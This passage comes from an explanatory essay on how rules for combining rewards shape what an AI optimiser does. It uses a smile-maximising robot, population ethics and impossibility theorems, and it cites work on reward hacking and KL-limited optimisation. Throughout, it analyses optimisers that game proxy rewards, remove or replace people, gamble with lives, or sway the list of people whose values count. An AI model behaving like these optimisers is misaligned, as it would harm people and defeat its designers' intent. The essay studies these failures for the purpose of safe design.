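Each part of the formula blocks a failure. Using people's own ratings means that a paralysed smile earns no reward unless people approve of it. Using the values they held at the start removes the motive to alter people, because the new values of someone altered to love everything would not count. Similarly, Hibbard fixed the list of people because the system could otherwise create new humans whose wishes were easier to satisfy.

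The limits on each rating rule out a utility monster, since nobody can contribute more than f(1). The function f also directs help to the people with the lowest ratings. For example, if f(u) = (3u − u²) ÷ 2, raising someone from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.135 to the sum, while raising someone from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.065.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) keeps the dead on the list with a rating of 0, which protects people from removal, as a fixed roster does. But Hibbard points out that a person who gives every future the same rating has no effect on the system's choices. If that rating is always 0, the person's death does not lower the score unless other people on the list object.

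The same f discourages gambling with any one person's life. An even chance of a rating of 0 or 1 scores 0.5, while a certain rating of 0.5 scores 0.625. But if all the ratings start out equal, the formula gives the same score to a 1% chance that everyone's rating falls to 0 as to a certainty that 1% of people's ratings do. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may accept a higher risk of their own death than humanity should accept of extinction, because a population can replace individuals but not itself. Hibbard's formula accounts for this difference only if people's ratings already reflect it.

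### People who are not on the list

Someone born the day after the system starts has no rating, so they matter only as far as the people on the list care about them. The formula keeps the listed people's values fixed to prevent the machine from freezing their faces, so the system still serves those values after everyone on the list has died.

In 2012, Hibbard left open whether the system should update its list of people and relearn their values. He thought newborns needed to be included, but saw a risk in letting the formula change. By 2014, he thought the greater danger was a formula that no longer matched what people wanted, and compared using one to running today's world by the prejudices of past centuries. He wanted the system to redefine its formula periodically. He suggested that the list's current members decide by consensus who counts as human, which could include beings created in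 new ways.

Updating the list doesn't directly bring back the motive to create people, because the system always judges futures by its current list. But a system that foresees the update has a reason to influence it. If the next list would make it pursue different futures, it could raise its current score by discouraging births or persuading members to reject newcomers. Hibbard makes the update part of the system's definition, so it happens even when it would lower the score under the current formula. The system therefore can't decline to update, but it can still influence who is on the new list.

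Hibbard acknowledged that he couldn't prove the design avoids all unintended behaviour, and that nobody could compute its equations exactly. He argued that it would not cause human extinction, because every sane person would give that future almost the lowest possible rating. His argument is persuasive if the modelled people understand what they are rating, but they explore only a short stretch of each future and could miss a harm that doesn't show there.

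### Charging for each additional being

Other formulas let the population change but try to make crowds of faint smilers unattractive. A critical-level total subtracts a fixed amount c for each being:

Σ (uᵢ − c).

Adding someone raises the score only if they are above c. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022) explain in *Revisiting variable-value population principles* that this rule avoids the Repugnant Conclusion exactly when c is positive.

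In the resource model, where a being needs k units to exist and x more to smile at √x, the optimiser maximises

R(√x − c) ÷ (k + x).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best intensity as

√x = c + √(c² + k).

With R = 1,000 and c = 1, the optimiser creates about 146 beings smiling at 2.4 when upkeep k is 1, and 250 smiling at 2 when k is 0.0001. The smile never drops below 2c, however low upkeep falls. With k at 0.0001, a simple total would favour five million beings smiling at 0.01.

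This is an improvement, but it doesn't stop proliferation. If technology also cuts the resources each smile needs by 99%, the optimiser can support 100 times as many beings at the same intensity.

Subtracting c for each person also rewards removing people who score below c. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal score 9, 8 and 2, and c = 5. The total is 4 + 3 − 3 = 4, and removing Cal raises it to 7. The optimiser then stops because Ben is above 5. An optimiser maximising the average would remove him too. As with an average, counting whole lives removes the reward for killing people whose remaining lives are worth living, but not the reward for preventing births below c.

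A designer can introduce a critical level by accident. In the ten-hour example, for instance, lowering every camera reading by 1 subtracted 1 from the total for every person-hour.

A positive c can also make adding a suffering person score better than adding many people with positive wellbeing. With c = 1, adding one person at −5 lowers the total by 6, while adding 100 people at 0.9 lowers it by 10. Bossert and colleagues note that a critical-level total avoids this Sadistic Conclusion only when c is zero, which brings back the Repugnant Conclusion.

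An average can act as a critical-level total without anyone choosing a critical level. Suppose a large population of Z people averages c, and the choice is which group of n people to add. The new average is

c + Σ (uᵢ − c) ÷ (Z + n),

where the sum covers only the added people. If Z is large enough, the denominator is almost the same for every group, so the best group is the one with the highest critical-level total. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves this result and gives the size that Z has to exceed. A designer who averages over everyone who has ever lived is therefore charging each newcomer roughly the average of past lives.

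### Making additional people count for less

Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, began from the thought that adding people is more valuable when there are few of them. His proposal leads to variable-value formulas, which multiply the average by a function g of the number of people:

g(n) × average.

One mixed formula multiplies average wellbeing by g(n), where n is the number of people. If g(n) = n, the formula gives the total. If g is a positive constant, it ranks outcomes as the average does. Bossert and colleagues report that such a formula avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only if g has an upper limit.

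One suitable choice is g(n) = n ÷ (n + L), where the designer picks L. When n is much smaller than L, the formula ranks outcomes much as a total does. When n is much larger, g is close to 1 and the formula resembles an average. In the resource model, the best spending per being works out as

x = k + R/L.

With R = 1,000 and L = 100, the optimiser makes about 83 beings smiling at 3.3 when k = 1. As k approaches zero, the number of beings approaches 100 and their smiles approach about 3.2. The population can't exceed L, however easy technology makes it to create beings. Of the formulas that let the population change, this one comes closest to stopping proliferation.

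This formula is less effective at discouraging the removal of people. The score is the total divided by n + L, so removing someone raises it whenever their own value is below the current score. With L = 100, ten people who average 6 have a score of 0.55, so removing almost any of them would lower it. With 10,000 people who average 6, the score is 5.94, and removing anyone below that would raise it.

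A larger L protects more people but permits a larger crowd. L must be at least 72 billion to protect everyone who scores at least a tenth of the average in a population of eight billion. If upkeep is low enough, the optimiser will then aim for nearly 72 billion beings.

*Killing and Average Utility* (2010), a blog post, quotes Hurka's answer about killing. He thought it foolish to expect a principle for comparing populations to be the only principle in an acceptable moral theory, since others must forbid killing existing people. That defends the formula well as ethics, but an optimiser has only the constraints its designers give it, and Hurka's formula doesn't include one against killing.

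Ng (1989), in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?*, also described a total that gives less weight to additional people, but only for cases where our own interests are at stake and we choose to be partial. He favoured the ordinary total for impartial comparisons and accepted the Repugnant Conclusion. *The diminishing marginal value of happy people* argues that Hurka's version, a compromise between the total and the average, is no improvement on either.

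### Capping the total

A cap treats every total above some limit C as equal to C. Parfit considered and rejected a related idea, the Limited Quantity View. Mulgan (2001) argues in *What's really wrong with the limited quantity view?* that Parfit's objection fails, but offers a more general objection that he thinks defeats a broad range of utilitarian theories.

A cap reduces the appeal of gambling. Suppose the total is 100, and a gamble offers an even chance of 201 or nothing. The expected total is 100.5, so an optimiser of the total accepts. If it accepts ten such gambles in a row, each of which either slightly more than doubles the total or ends everything, the chance that anything survives is 1 in 1,024. With the cap and C = 100, the optimiser would refuse the first gamble.

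Growiec and Prettner find a similar effect in their model of advanced AI. With realistic aversion to risk, a planner acting for humanity would give up a great deal to prevent extinction. The gains from rapid growth can outweigh the risk of losing everything only if the value of each moment has no upper limit.

But a cap doesn't determine whether the optimiser produces many beings with faint smiles or a few with broad ones. With R = 1,000, k = 1 and C = 100, eleven beings smiling at 9.1 reach the cap, and so do 989 beings smiling at about 0.1, so both options score the same. If 500 beings are already smiling at 1, the optimiser can also let 400 of them die without lowering its score.

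### Scoring by the worst-off

In 2014, Hibbard considered replacing his sum with the lowest rating on the list, following John Rawls's view that inequalities should benefit the least well-off. He decided against it partly because the system would then help only the least contented person. It would also get stuck if that person could not be satisfied. If someone died, giving them a permanent rating of 0 would leave the system nothing it could improve, while dropping them from the calculation would reward the system for their death.

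The problem gets worse when the population can vary. Zuber (2018), in *Population-adjusted egalitarianism*, points out that one existing version ranks a single person above any population whose worst-off member is even slightly less happy. To fix this, he multiplies the lowest score by a weight that grows with the population if that score is positive, and leaves negative scores unchanged.

The weight corrects the preference for tiny populations, but it doesn't protect the person at the bottom. Suppose it equals the number of people. Ann, Ben and Cal, at 9, 8 and 2, then score 3 × 2 = 6. Removing Cal raises the score to 2 × 8 = 16. For his removal not to raise the score, the weight for three people would have to be at least four times the weight for two.

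### A compromise that tips over

Growiec and Prettner's exponent ν gives an average at 0, a total at 1, and a mixture of the two in between. A designer might expect a value near the middle to produce a moderate population.

In the resource model, the quantity to maximise is n^ν × √x, with n = R/(k + x). Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives

1/(2x) = ν/(k + x), so x = k/(2ν − 1).

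This works only if ν is greater than ½. At or below ½, the score keeps rising as each being gets more, so the optimiser gives everything to one being. With R = 1,000, the results are:

| Exponent ν | Beings at k = 1 | Beings at k = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (total) | 500 | 5,000,000 |
| 0.75 | 333 | 3,333,333 |
| 0.6 | 167 | 1,666,667 |
| 0.51 | 20 | 196,078 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The number of beings falls continuously as ν approaches ½, but when upkeep is low it falls so steeply that changing the exponent by 0.01 takes it from nearly 200,000 to one. Unlike the multiplier with L, n^ν has no upper limit, so it can't keep the population moderate as technology improves.

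The tipping point also depends on facts the designer may not know. If smiles grow as x^0.6 instead of x^0.5, it moves to ν = 0.6. At k = 0.0001, setting ν = 0.55 gives about 909,000 beings if smiles grow as x^0.5, but only one if they grow as x^0.6.

Economists have found similar thresholds in models where populations reproduce. Boucekkine, Fabbri and Gozzi (2014), in *Egalitarianism under population change*, use the same kind of exponent in a model economy where people are the only productive resource and raising a child has a cost. Even with the full total, the best policy depends on how long people live. If lives are long enough, the population should grow. With shorter lives it should shrink towards zero, and below a second threshold births should stop, so humanity dies out in finite time. *Life span and the problem of optimal population size* reports that the average leads to extinction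 in finite time whenever lives are finite.

### Adding theories together

A designer could also score outcomes by several theories and add the results, with weights that reflect how much people care about each. The theories use different units, so each needs rescaling, for example by giving its best achievable outcome a score of 1. Similar weights would probably favour outcomes that do fairly well on every theory.

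The resource model shows that they may not. At k = 1, the highest total is 500 and the highest average is about 31.6. If each counts for half after rescaling, the scores are:

| Beings | Share of the best total | Share of the best average | Half of each, added | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 1 | **0.53** | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.25** |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
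| 500 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.03 |

When the total has 50% of the weight, the best choice is one being. Raising the weight to 52% changes the best choice to 500 beings, and the compromises lose in both cases. Scoring each outcome by the lower of its two shares does give a moderate result, 16 beings smiling at 7.8.

Rescaling causes further trouble because the best achievable outcome changes with the system's abilities. Suppose the designer fixes the scales at k = 1, and upkeep later falls to 0.0001. The total can now reach 100 times its old maximum, while the average can hardly rise, so the total dominates the sum. If the designer fixes the scales after the change, the rule that takes the lower share favours about 1,580 beings smiling at 0.8 rather than 16. An error in one theory can also make one term dominate the sum. If a faulty definition lets one term reach a million when the others stop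 at 1, an optimiser maximising the sum will pursue that term almost exclusively.

The weights are also hard to settle. A system might infer them from people's reactions to cases such as the Mere Addition Paradox and the Repugnant Conclusion. But someone who finds the steps of the paradox persuasive may still recoil from the Repugnant Conclusion, so the weight they give to totals could depend on which case they hear first.

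### Limiting how hard the system optimises

Designers can also keep the formula and restrict the search. Suppose the waiting-room robot considers plans of the kind a human comedian might suggest, and one in a million of these would paralyse the visitor's face. If the robot picks the best of 100 plans, there is a 0.01% chance that a harmful one is among them, but if it picks the best of ten million, there is almost certain to be one.

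A common method when training language models is to penalise the system for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this training. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the new policy makes choices that the old one would rarely have made. The best policy under this penalty chooses each plan with a probability proportional to

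p × e^(score/β),

where p is the plan's probability under the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose ordinary plans score 5 and the harmful one-in-a-million plan scores 10. The odds in favour of choosing the harmful plan are about 0.00015 to 1 when β = 1 and about 17 to 1 when β = 0.3.

The aggregation rule matters here because it determines how large the scores can get. If the score is a total and the rare plan fills a warehouse with artificial smilers worth 50,000, the odds still favour that plan by about five thousand trillion to one, even with β = 1,000. A designer can choose a safe β for a score capped at 10, but not for a total with an unknown maximum.

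*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, supports limiting optimisation. It concludes that strong optimisation can turn small flaws in a proxy into systematic exploitation, and that quality suffers when training moves a model far from its reference policy. But it also warns that limiting optimisation doesn't repair an unreliable reward, so designers need to improve the reward too.

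In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restrict the direction of training instead of its distance. They found that a model's parameters changed direction much more in training runs where it learned to exploit the reward than in clean runs. Their method confines each update to directions taken from a clean run. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, it delayed the exploitation and better preserved task performance. Delaying exploitation is weaker than preventing it, but it is useful if developers can stop training in time.

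Better training technique may not be enough either. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted simple grid environments, originally built to study safety in reinforcement learning, for language models. Based on the results, it describes reward hacking as a structural consequence of having capable models optimise proxies, rather than an accident of particular training choices.

Another approach is to make the system do well on many proxies at once. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of plausible rewards, all sufficiently correlated with the true one. The five ways of adding up smiles could form such a set. In the ten-hour example, suppose we divide each option's score on each rule by the best score on that rule, then rank the options by their worst result. Option B, with 30 people smiling once for an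 hour, comes first with 0.13. The many short smiles and the constant faint one each get 0.1, the lone survivor in C gets 0.025, and the single intense smile in D gets 0.0125.

This penalises options that do well on one rule by sacrificing the others. It does not protect against an error that all the rules share, and all five take their readings from the same camera.

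## Why no formula satisfies every reasonable condition

Each repaired formula fixes one fault but keeps or creates another. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that such faults are unavoidable. In each of his six impossibility theorems, he lists a few conditions that seem hard to deny and shows that no ranking of populations can meet them all.

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, reproduces the simplest one. Its four conditions concern welfare, meaning how well a whole life goes for the person living it, and they apply only when other things are equal:

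- **Quality.** At least one population in which everyone has an equally excellent life is at least as good as any population, however large, of lives barely worth living.
- **Inequality Aversion.** Take a group of well-off people, a lower level of welfare and any level in between. If enough people are at the lower level, it would be at least as good for everyone to be at the one in between.
- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, that population is better.
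- **Dominance Addition.** Making everyone in a population better off while adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make things worse.

Inequality Aversion is a weaker condition than its name suggests. Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, notes that it is compatible with a theory on which a hundred people must rise from 0 to 10 to make up for one person falling from 20 to 10. The condition mainly excludes theories that give the best-off absolute priority. Dominance Addition is also easier to accept than the first step of Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox, because it covers only cases where the existing people gain.

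### How the cycle closes

The proof needs only four worlds. This version follows Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, with numbers added. A life at 100 is excellent, and lives at 1, 2 and 3 are barely worth living.

| World | People and their welfare |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 people at 100 |
| 2 | The same 10 at 101, and another 1,990 at 1 |
| 3 | 2,000 people at 2 |
| 4 | 2,000 people at 3 |

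1. **World 2 is at least as good as World 1**, by Dominance Addition. The ten people gain, and the others have lives worth living.
2. **World 3 is at least as good as World 2**, by Inequality Aversion. Ten people lose 99 each, and 1,990 people gain 1 each.
3. **World 4 is better than World 3**, by Egalitarian Dominance.
4. **World 1 is at least as good as World 4**, by Quality.

The first three steps imply that World 4 is better than World 1, which contradicts the last step. Any ranking of the four worlds therefore violates at least one condition.

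The proof doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If 1,990 people seem too few to justify the ten people's loss, the number can be a million, because Inequality Aversion guarantees that some number is enough. If Quality seems to hold only for larger populations, the proof can start with ten billion people. Nor does welfare need a natural unit, because the proof only compares welfare levels with each other and with zero, and never adds or averages them.

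Huemer used almost the same sequence to argue for the Repugnant Conclusion, which we accept if we give up Quality. The theorem doesn't determine which condition to give up.

### Which condition each rule breaks

| Rule | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | Broken here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | Quality |
| Average | 100 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | Dominance Addition |
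| Peak | 100 | 101 | 2 | 3 | Inequality Aversion |
| Total capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Egalitarian Dominance |
| Critical-level total, c = 5 | 950 | −7,000 | −6,000 | −4,000 | Dominance Addition |
| Total for a fixed roster of the first ten | 1,000 | 1,010 | 20 | 30 | Inequality Aversion |
| Average × n^0.75, for n people | 562 | 449 | 598 | 897 | Quality and Dominance Addition |

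The total breaks Quality because enough lives at 3 outweigh any number at 100. The average breaks Dominance Addition because the newcomers reduce it from 100 to 1.5, even though nobody is worse off. The fixed roster breaks Inequality Aversion because the 1,990 people who gain in World 3 aren't on it.

The last row shows the compromise between an average and a total, with an exponent of 0.75. The compromise breaks two conditions, while the average and the total each break only one. It ranks World 1 above World 2, as the average does, and World 4 above World 1, as the total does.

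### Why learning from people doesn't help

A return is a single number, so a system that maximises it has a complete ranking of all the outcomes it can score. The theorem applies to that ranking if those outcomes include populations of different sizes.

Peter Eckersley, who worked at the Partnership on AI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued that this is a practical problem for any system that makes high-stakes decisions about people's lives. His examples include autonomous weapons, risk scores in criminal justice and software that allocates doctors' time. Britain's National Health Service uses a measure that values each year of life by its quality, and he argued that the impossibility theorems apply to such measures and to any AI system that implements them.

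Eckersley argues that having the system learn its objective from people does not avoid the problem if the result is still a complete ranking, because any such ranking has to break at least one condition. The people teaching the system may also contradict themselves when they compare outcomes two at a time.

A common way of learning a reward from such comparisons is to give each outcome a score. The further one score is above another, the more likely the system predicts people are to choose the higher-scoring outcome. Suppose trainers ask equally often about each of the four comparisons in the proof, and people always answer as the conditions require. The gaps between the scores have to add up to zero around the cycle, and the best fit makes every gap zero. The system therefore learns that all four worlds are equally good, although everyone said that World 4 was better than World 3. If the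 trainers ask about one comparison less often than the others, the system learns to contradict people's answer to that one. Which condition it breaks then depends on how often the trainers happened to ask about each comparison.

### Leaving some comparisons open

Eckersley concludes that high-stakes systems should not have a complete ranking of outcomes. One alternative is a partial order, in which the system can judge one outcome better than another, judge them equal or leave them unranked. He thinks this fits people who are torn between objectives. Existing methods, in his view, treat "I can't say" as a sign that the person knows nothing or finds the options about equally good.

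He proves that leaving one comparison in the cycle open is never enough. Suppose the system doesn't rank World 1 against World 4 but accepts the other three comparisons. Those three already imply that World 4 is better than World 1, so the comparison isn't open. The same argument works for any other single comparison, so at least two have to stay open.

Eckersley states this as a claim that at least two *conditions* must be uncertain, but whether that holds depends on how we read Dominance Addition. If it requires only that the change not make things worse, leaving Worlds 1 and 2 unranked satisfies it. Two comparisons are then still open, but only one condition is unmet, and no partial order can meet them all. Arrhenius (1999) proves a related theorem with five conditions in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, showing that allowing unranked populations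 doesn't remove the conflict.

Eckersley cites the philosopher John Broome's idea that the neutral level of welfare is vague. A simple rule based on this idea uses a range of critical levels, such as 0 to 5, and ranks one outcome above another only if its critical-level total is higher at every level in the range. World 2 beats World 1 by 2,000 at a critical level of 0 but loses by 7,950 at 5, and World 4 beats World 1 by 5,000 at 0 but loses by 4,950 at 5, so the rule leaves both pairs unranked. It ranks World 3 above World 2 and World 4 above World 3, so it leaves only two comparisons open, the fewest possible.

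Parfit also came to think that some populations are only imprecisely comparable, because quality of life and quantity of welfare are different values. On his view, a slight loss of quality for the best-off could make two worlds impossible to rank precisely, which would block the gradual slide towards lives barely worth living. Arrhenius doubts that quality has to fall in such a slide, because a life could contain all the best things and still be barely worth living if it also contained enough suffering. A slide from excellent lives to poor ones would then lose none of the best things, and Parfit's reason for calling the worlds imprecisely comparable would disappear.

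### What should the system do when it can't rank its options?

Eckersley considers this the biggest difficulty with partial orders. He suggests that the system could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, search for a clearly better option, treat the unranked options as equally good, or do research to break the tie. He thinks none of these is ideal, although some will work in particular applications.

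Treating unranked options as equal can be disastrous. Under the rule with critical levels from 0 to 5, a system in World 4 could move to World 1 and then to World 2, because it can't rank either move as a loss. It would have removed 1,990 people and ended in a world it ranks below World 4.

Searching harder may not narrow the choice much. If a being's welfare equals its smile, and the resource model has 1,000 units and an upkeep of 1, the rule doesn't rank 500 beings smiling at 1 against about ten smiling at 10, or against many populations in between. When upkeep falls to 0.0001, the unranked options run from ten beings to five million, so the rule leaves open most of what the designer wanted it to decide.

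It is safer for the system to do nothing unless a change is better at every critical level in the range. It could then still make an existing person smile more, but it wouldn't add people at 2 or remove someone who is at 2 unless the change also brought large enough gains to others. This protection depends on having an option that counts as doing nothing, and some decisions have none. For example, a system that divides a fertility clinic's budget affects who is born whichever way it divides the money.

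Eckersley's other proposal is to give each comparison a probability, such as a 70% chance that one outcome is better than another. He proves that in a cycle of n steps, at least one step has a probability of 1/n or more of violating a condition. This is because every complete ranking gets at least one step wrong, so the probabilities of error add up to at least 1. With four steps, at least one has a 25% chance or more of being wrong. If someone is certain of Egalitarian Dominance, at least one of the other three steps has a chance of a third or more.

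Suppose the system gives each of the four steps a 25% chance of being wrong. If it always makes a change that is more likely than not to be an improvement, it moves from World 1 to 2, 3 and 4 and back to 1, with 75% confidence each time. Eckersley suggests choosing at random among options that are likely enough to be best, or asking a person when no option is clearly best. Random choice would still violate the conditions sometimes, but it wouldn't always sacrifice the same objective.

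Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't disempower others, unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. The resource model suggests that uncertainty about the formula isn't enough to prevent this. The optimiser can use more resources to make the same beings smile more broadly, which is better at every critical level, so it has a reason to take resources from people even though it is unsure how to value populations. Eckersley's exception might cover this case, since people who keep resources for themselves obstruct almost any objective, but then the conjecture offers them little protection.

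### Accepting one of the conclusions

The most direct reply to the theorem is to give up one of its conditions. Huemer and Tännsjö give up Quality, and a defender of averaging can give up Dominance Addition. Both positions are consistent with the theorem. Eckersley objects that people disagree too much about which condition to drop for anyone to build one answer into a system with power over others. That is a good reason for caution, but the objection also applies to his own proposal, because somebody has to decide which comparisons to leave open.

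Giving up Quality doesn't solve the problem either. *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) replaces it with a weaker condition that is harder to reject. The new condition comes close to denying the Very Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a population combining terrible lives with a great many barely worth living can be better than one with only excellent lives. Ranking populations by their total leads to this conclusion. For example, ten people at −100 and 1,000 people at 3 have a total of 2,000, twice that of World 1. Thomas found a mistake in the proof of Arrhenius's strengthened theorem, but a slightly weaker version still holds.

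Others might give up the assumption that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Arrhenius, in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, argues that he can prove the theorems without the assumption. A designer who uses a numerical reward can't drop it anyway, because "higher than" is transitive for numbers.

### Adding the evaluator's state of mind

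Aliman and Kester argue that the theorem doesn't apply once the formula includes the present mental states of the people making the judgement. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, write such a formula as

U_x(s, a, s′),

where x is the person judging, s is the starting state, a is the action and s′ is the outcome. They call it a "perspectival fallacy" to score outcomes from a detached viewpoint and then describe the results as repugnant, since repugnance is a reaction of the people judging. In *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester (2022) repeat that formulas of this broader kind escape the theorems, and list Eckersley's uncertain objectives as another way out.

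Their formula explains how someone can reject a move from World 4 to World 1, which would mean losing 1,990 people, yet choose World 1 for an empty planet.

But suppose Ann faces an empty planet with four buttons, one for each world. The person judging, the starting state and the kind of action are the same for all four, so only the outcome differs. Her formula still gives each world a number, and ranking the worlds by those numbers breaks at least one condition, whatever she feels. So adding inputs to a formula doesn't help as long as its output is a single number.

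In *Transformative AI Governance and AI-Empowered Ethical Enhancement Through Preemptive Simulations*, Aliman and Kester accept that the theorems are sound but deny that they make a consequentialist goal function unfeasible. They are right, because a society could build a formula that models its members' judgements and accept that it will break whichever condition they care about least. This still means giving up a condition, but the public chooses which one.

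Judging each change from its own starting point could also let an optimiser that controls the order of proposals get approval for an outcome the original population would have refused. People in World 1 might approve the move to World 2, people in World 2 might approve the move to World 3, and everyone in World 3 would welcome World 4. Yet the people in World 1 might have rejected World 4 if the optimiser had offered it directly.

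### Systems that don't decide who exists

The theorem may matter to designers even though present systems seldom decide who exists. Eckersley argues that the same tensions already affect small decisions by bureaucracies and decision-support software, and that supervisors may not question what the software recommends.

The designer is right about the waiting-room robot. If the robot always has the same visitors for the same time, Quality and Dominance Addition don't apply, because they compare populations of different sizes. A total meets the other two conditions, and an average gives the same ranking. Eckersley's answer is more convincing for medical software, which can affect how long patients live and whether they have children. He also points to impossibility results about fairness, which concern a different conflict and can apply even when nobody's existence depends on the decision.

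A system that controls how long something lasts can face a similar cycle with hours in place of people. Ten superb hours could become ten slightly better ones followed by 1,990 dull ones, then 2,000 hours at 2, and finally 2,000 at 3. Inequality Aversion is less compelling here because evening out the hours of one life isn't a matter of fairness between people. Someone who prefers the ten superb hours can therefore reject that condition more easily than in the original case.

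### Smiles in place of welfare

The theorem's conditions are about welfare, but a smile reward scores faces. The proof still works if we replace welfare with smile intensity, because it requires only that levels can be ranked and that there is a zero level. So no formula for combining smiles can meet all four conditions when they are restated in terms of smile intensity.

A designer has little reason to want those versions, though. Under Dominance Addition for smiles, it would be acceptable to add beings that smile faintly while in constant pain, and under Quality for smiles, a population of beaming mannequins could count as excellent. A reward that meets such a condition isn't necessarily better than one that breaks it.

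The theorem matters more if the designer replaces the camera with an instrument that measures welfare perfectly. The original conditions then apply, and no formula can satisfy them all. The theorem doesn't show that every formula is equally bad, or that breaking a condition will lead to disaster. Meeting the conditions wouldn't make a formula safe either, because none of them forbids killing. A formula that adds up welfare meets three of the four, yet it rewards letting a human die when the same resources could support 100 substitutes with a higher total.

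The theorem also covers every imaginable population, including those that no machine could create. A total breaks Quality only when one of the populations is enormous, and a designer could accept it for that reason. Whether the optimiser can create such a population depends on the upkeep of each being, and an optimiser rewarded for the total has a reason to reduce that upkeep.

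## Whether the combining rule is the real cause

A designer can make an ordinary sum of rewards equal the peak by rewarding the robot only for the amount by which each smile exceeds the best so far. If a visitor's smiles have intensities of 4, 7, 5 and 9, the rewards are 4, 3, 0 and 2, which add up to 9, the highest intensity.

This suggests an objection to blaming the combining rule for anything an optimiser does. If every rule is a sum of suitably defined rewards, there is only one rule, and the designer just has to define the rewards properly.

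### Writing the other rules as sums

Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, show that the trick works for any function f of the rewards in a run. The payment at each step is the change in f when the latest reward arrives:

f(r₁, …, r_t) − f(r₁, …, r_{t−1}).

When the robot adds up these payments, the middle terms cancel, as they do with potentials, and only the value of f for the whole run is left. For a single visitor, the five rules become:

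| Rule | Payment at each step | What the robot has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 1 if a smile has just started | Whether the visitor was already smiling |
| Total | The intensity of the smile | Nothing |
| Average | The change in the running average | The sum so far and the number of steps |
| Peak | The rise above the best smile so far, if any | The best smile so far |
| Duration | 1 if the smile is above the threshold | Nothing |

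When the reward is an average, the amount added at each step can be negative. Smiles of 6, 2 and 10 give running averages of 6, 4 and 6, so the amounts added are 6, −2 and 2.

The robot needs the memory in the last column, as Veviurko and colleagues showed for the peak. Nägele and colleagues found that earlier methods without such a memory failed even on a two-step problem. The robot also needs this information after training, so it must still receive the rewards or use a learned model to predict them (*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, 2026). A clinic that trained its robot on a peak therefore couldn't simply remove the camera afterwards.

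A discount also disrupts the cancelling. At γ = 0.9, the rewards of 4, 3, 0 and 2 add up to about 8.2 instead of 9.

Nägele and colleagues prove that, without a discount, every policy has the same expected return under the rewritten sum as under the original rule. The best policy therefore stays the same, which makes their method useful and also answers the objection. A robot rewarded for each rise in the peak still gambles after a good result and still neglects everyone except the person with the broadest smile.

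One of their experiments illustrates the same point. They trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft without letting it go too fast. Some agents lost reward in proportion to their highest speed, and others lost it at every step in proportion to the square of their speed. The agents penalised for their highest speed consistently found a better trade-off between a low top speed and the other goals of the landing. Both groups maximised a sum, but the designers had given each group's reward a different rule for combining speeds.

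### Which goals a sum can express

The reward hypothesis is the idea that a sum is always enough. In the computer scientist Richard Sutton's version, we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) prove exactly when this is true.

They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are records of everything a system observes and does, and between lotteries over histories. Four of their conditions come from the standard theory of expected utility. The preferences must be complete, leaving no pair of lotteries unranked, and transitive. The other two conditions are:

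- **Independence.** Mixing A and B with the same third lottery, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

If preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries. The reward for each step can then be the change in utility, as in Nägele and colleagues' method. Bowling and colleagues regard this as a trivial way to make the hypothesis true, because the reward may depend on the entire history. A system with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

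For a reward that depends only on the latest step, they add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Suppose one future is better than another, and we put the same step t in front of both. The difference in utility must then be γ(t) times what it was, and this factor can depend on t but not on the two futures. They prove that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when there is a utility function of the form

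u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where h is the rest of the history and γ(t) is between 0 and 1.

A total passes this test with γ(t) = 1, because a smile of 6 at the start adds 6 to every future. A peak fails because no single factor works for every pair of futures. Futures with peaks of 10 and 5 differ by 5, but after an initial smile of 6 they differ by only 4, which requires a factor of 0.8. Futures with peaks of 5 and 3 differ by 2, but after the same smile they don't differ at all, which requires a factor of 0. This is why the rewritten peak needs a memory.

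Some goals fail one of the first four conditions, and then no amount of memory helps. Bowling and colleagues discuss goals that maximise one quantity while keeping the expected value of another above a limit. Suppose the clinic wants as much smiling as possible, provided that visitors' expected comfort doesn't fall below zero:

| Plan | Expected smiling | Expected comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle jokes | 4 | 0 |
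| Insults | 10 | −1 |
| Quiet music | 0 | 2 |
| Gentle jokes or music, with equal chances | 2 | 1 |
| Insults or music, with equal chances | 5 | 0.5 |

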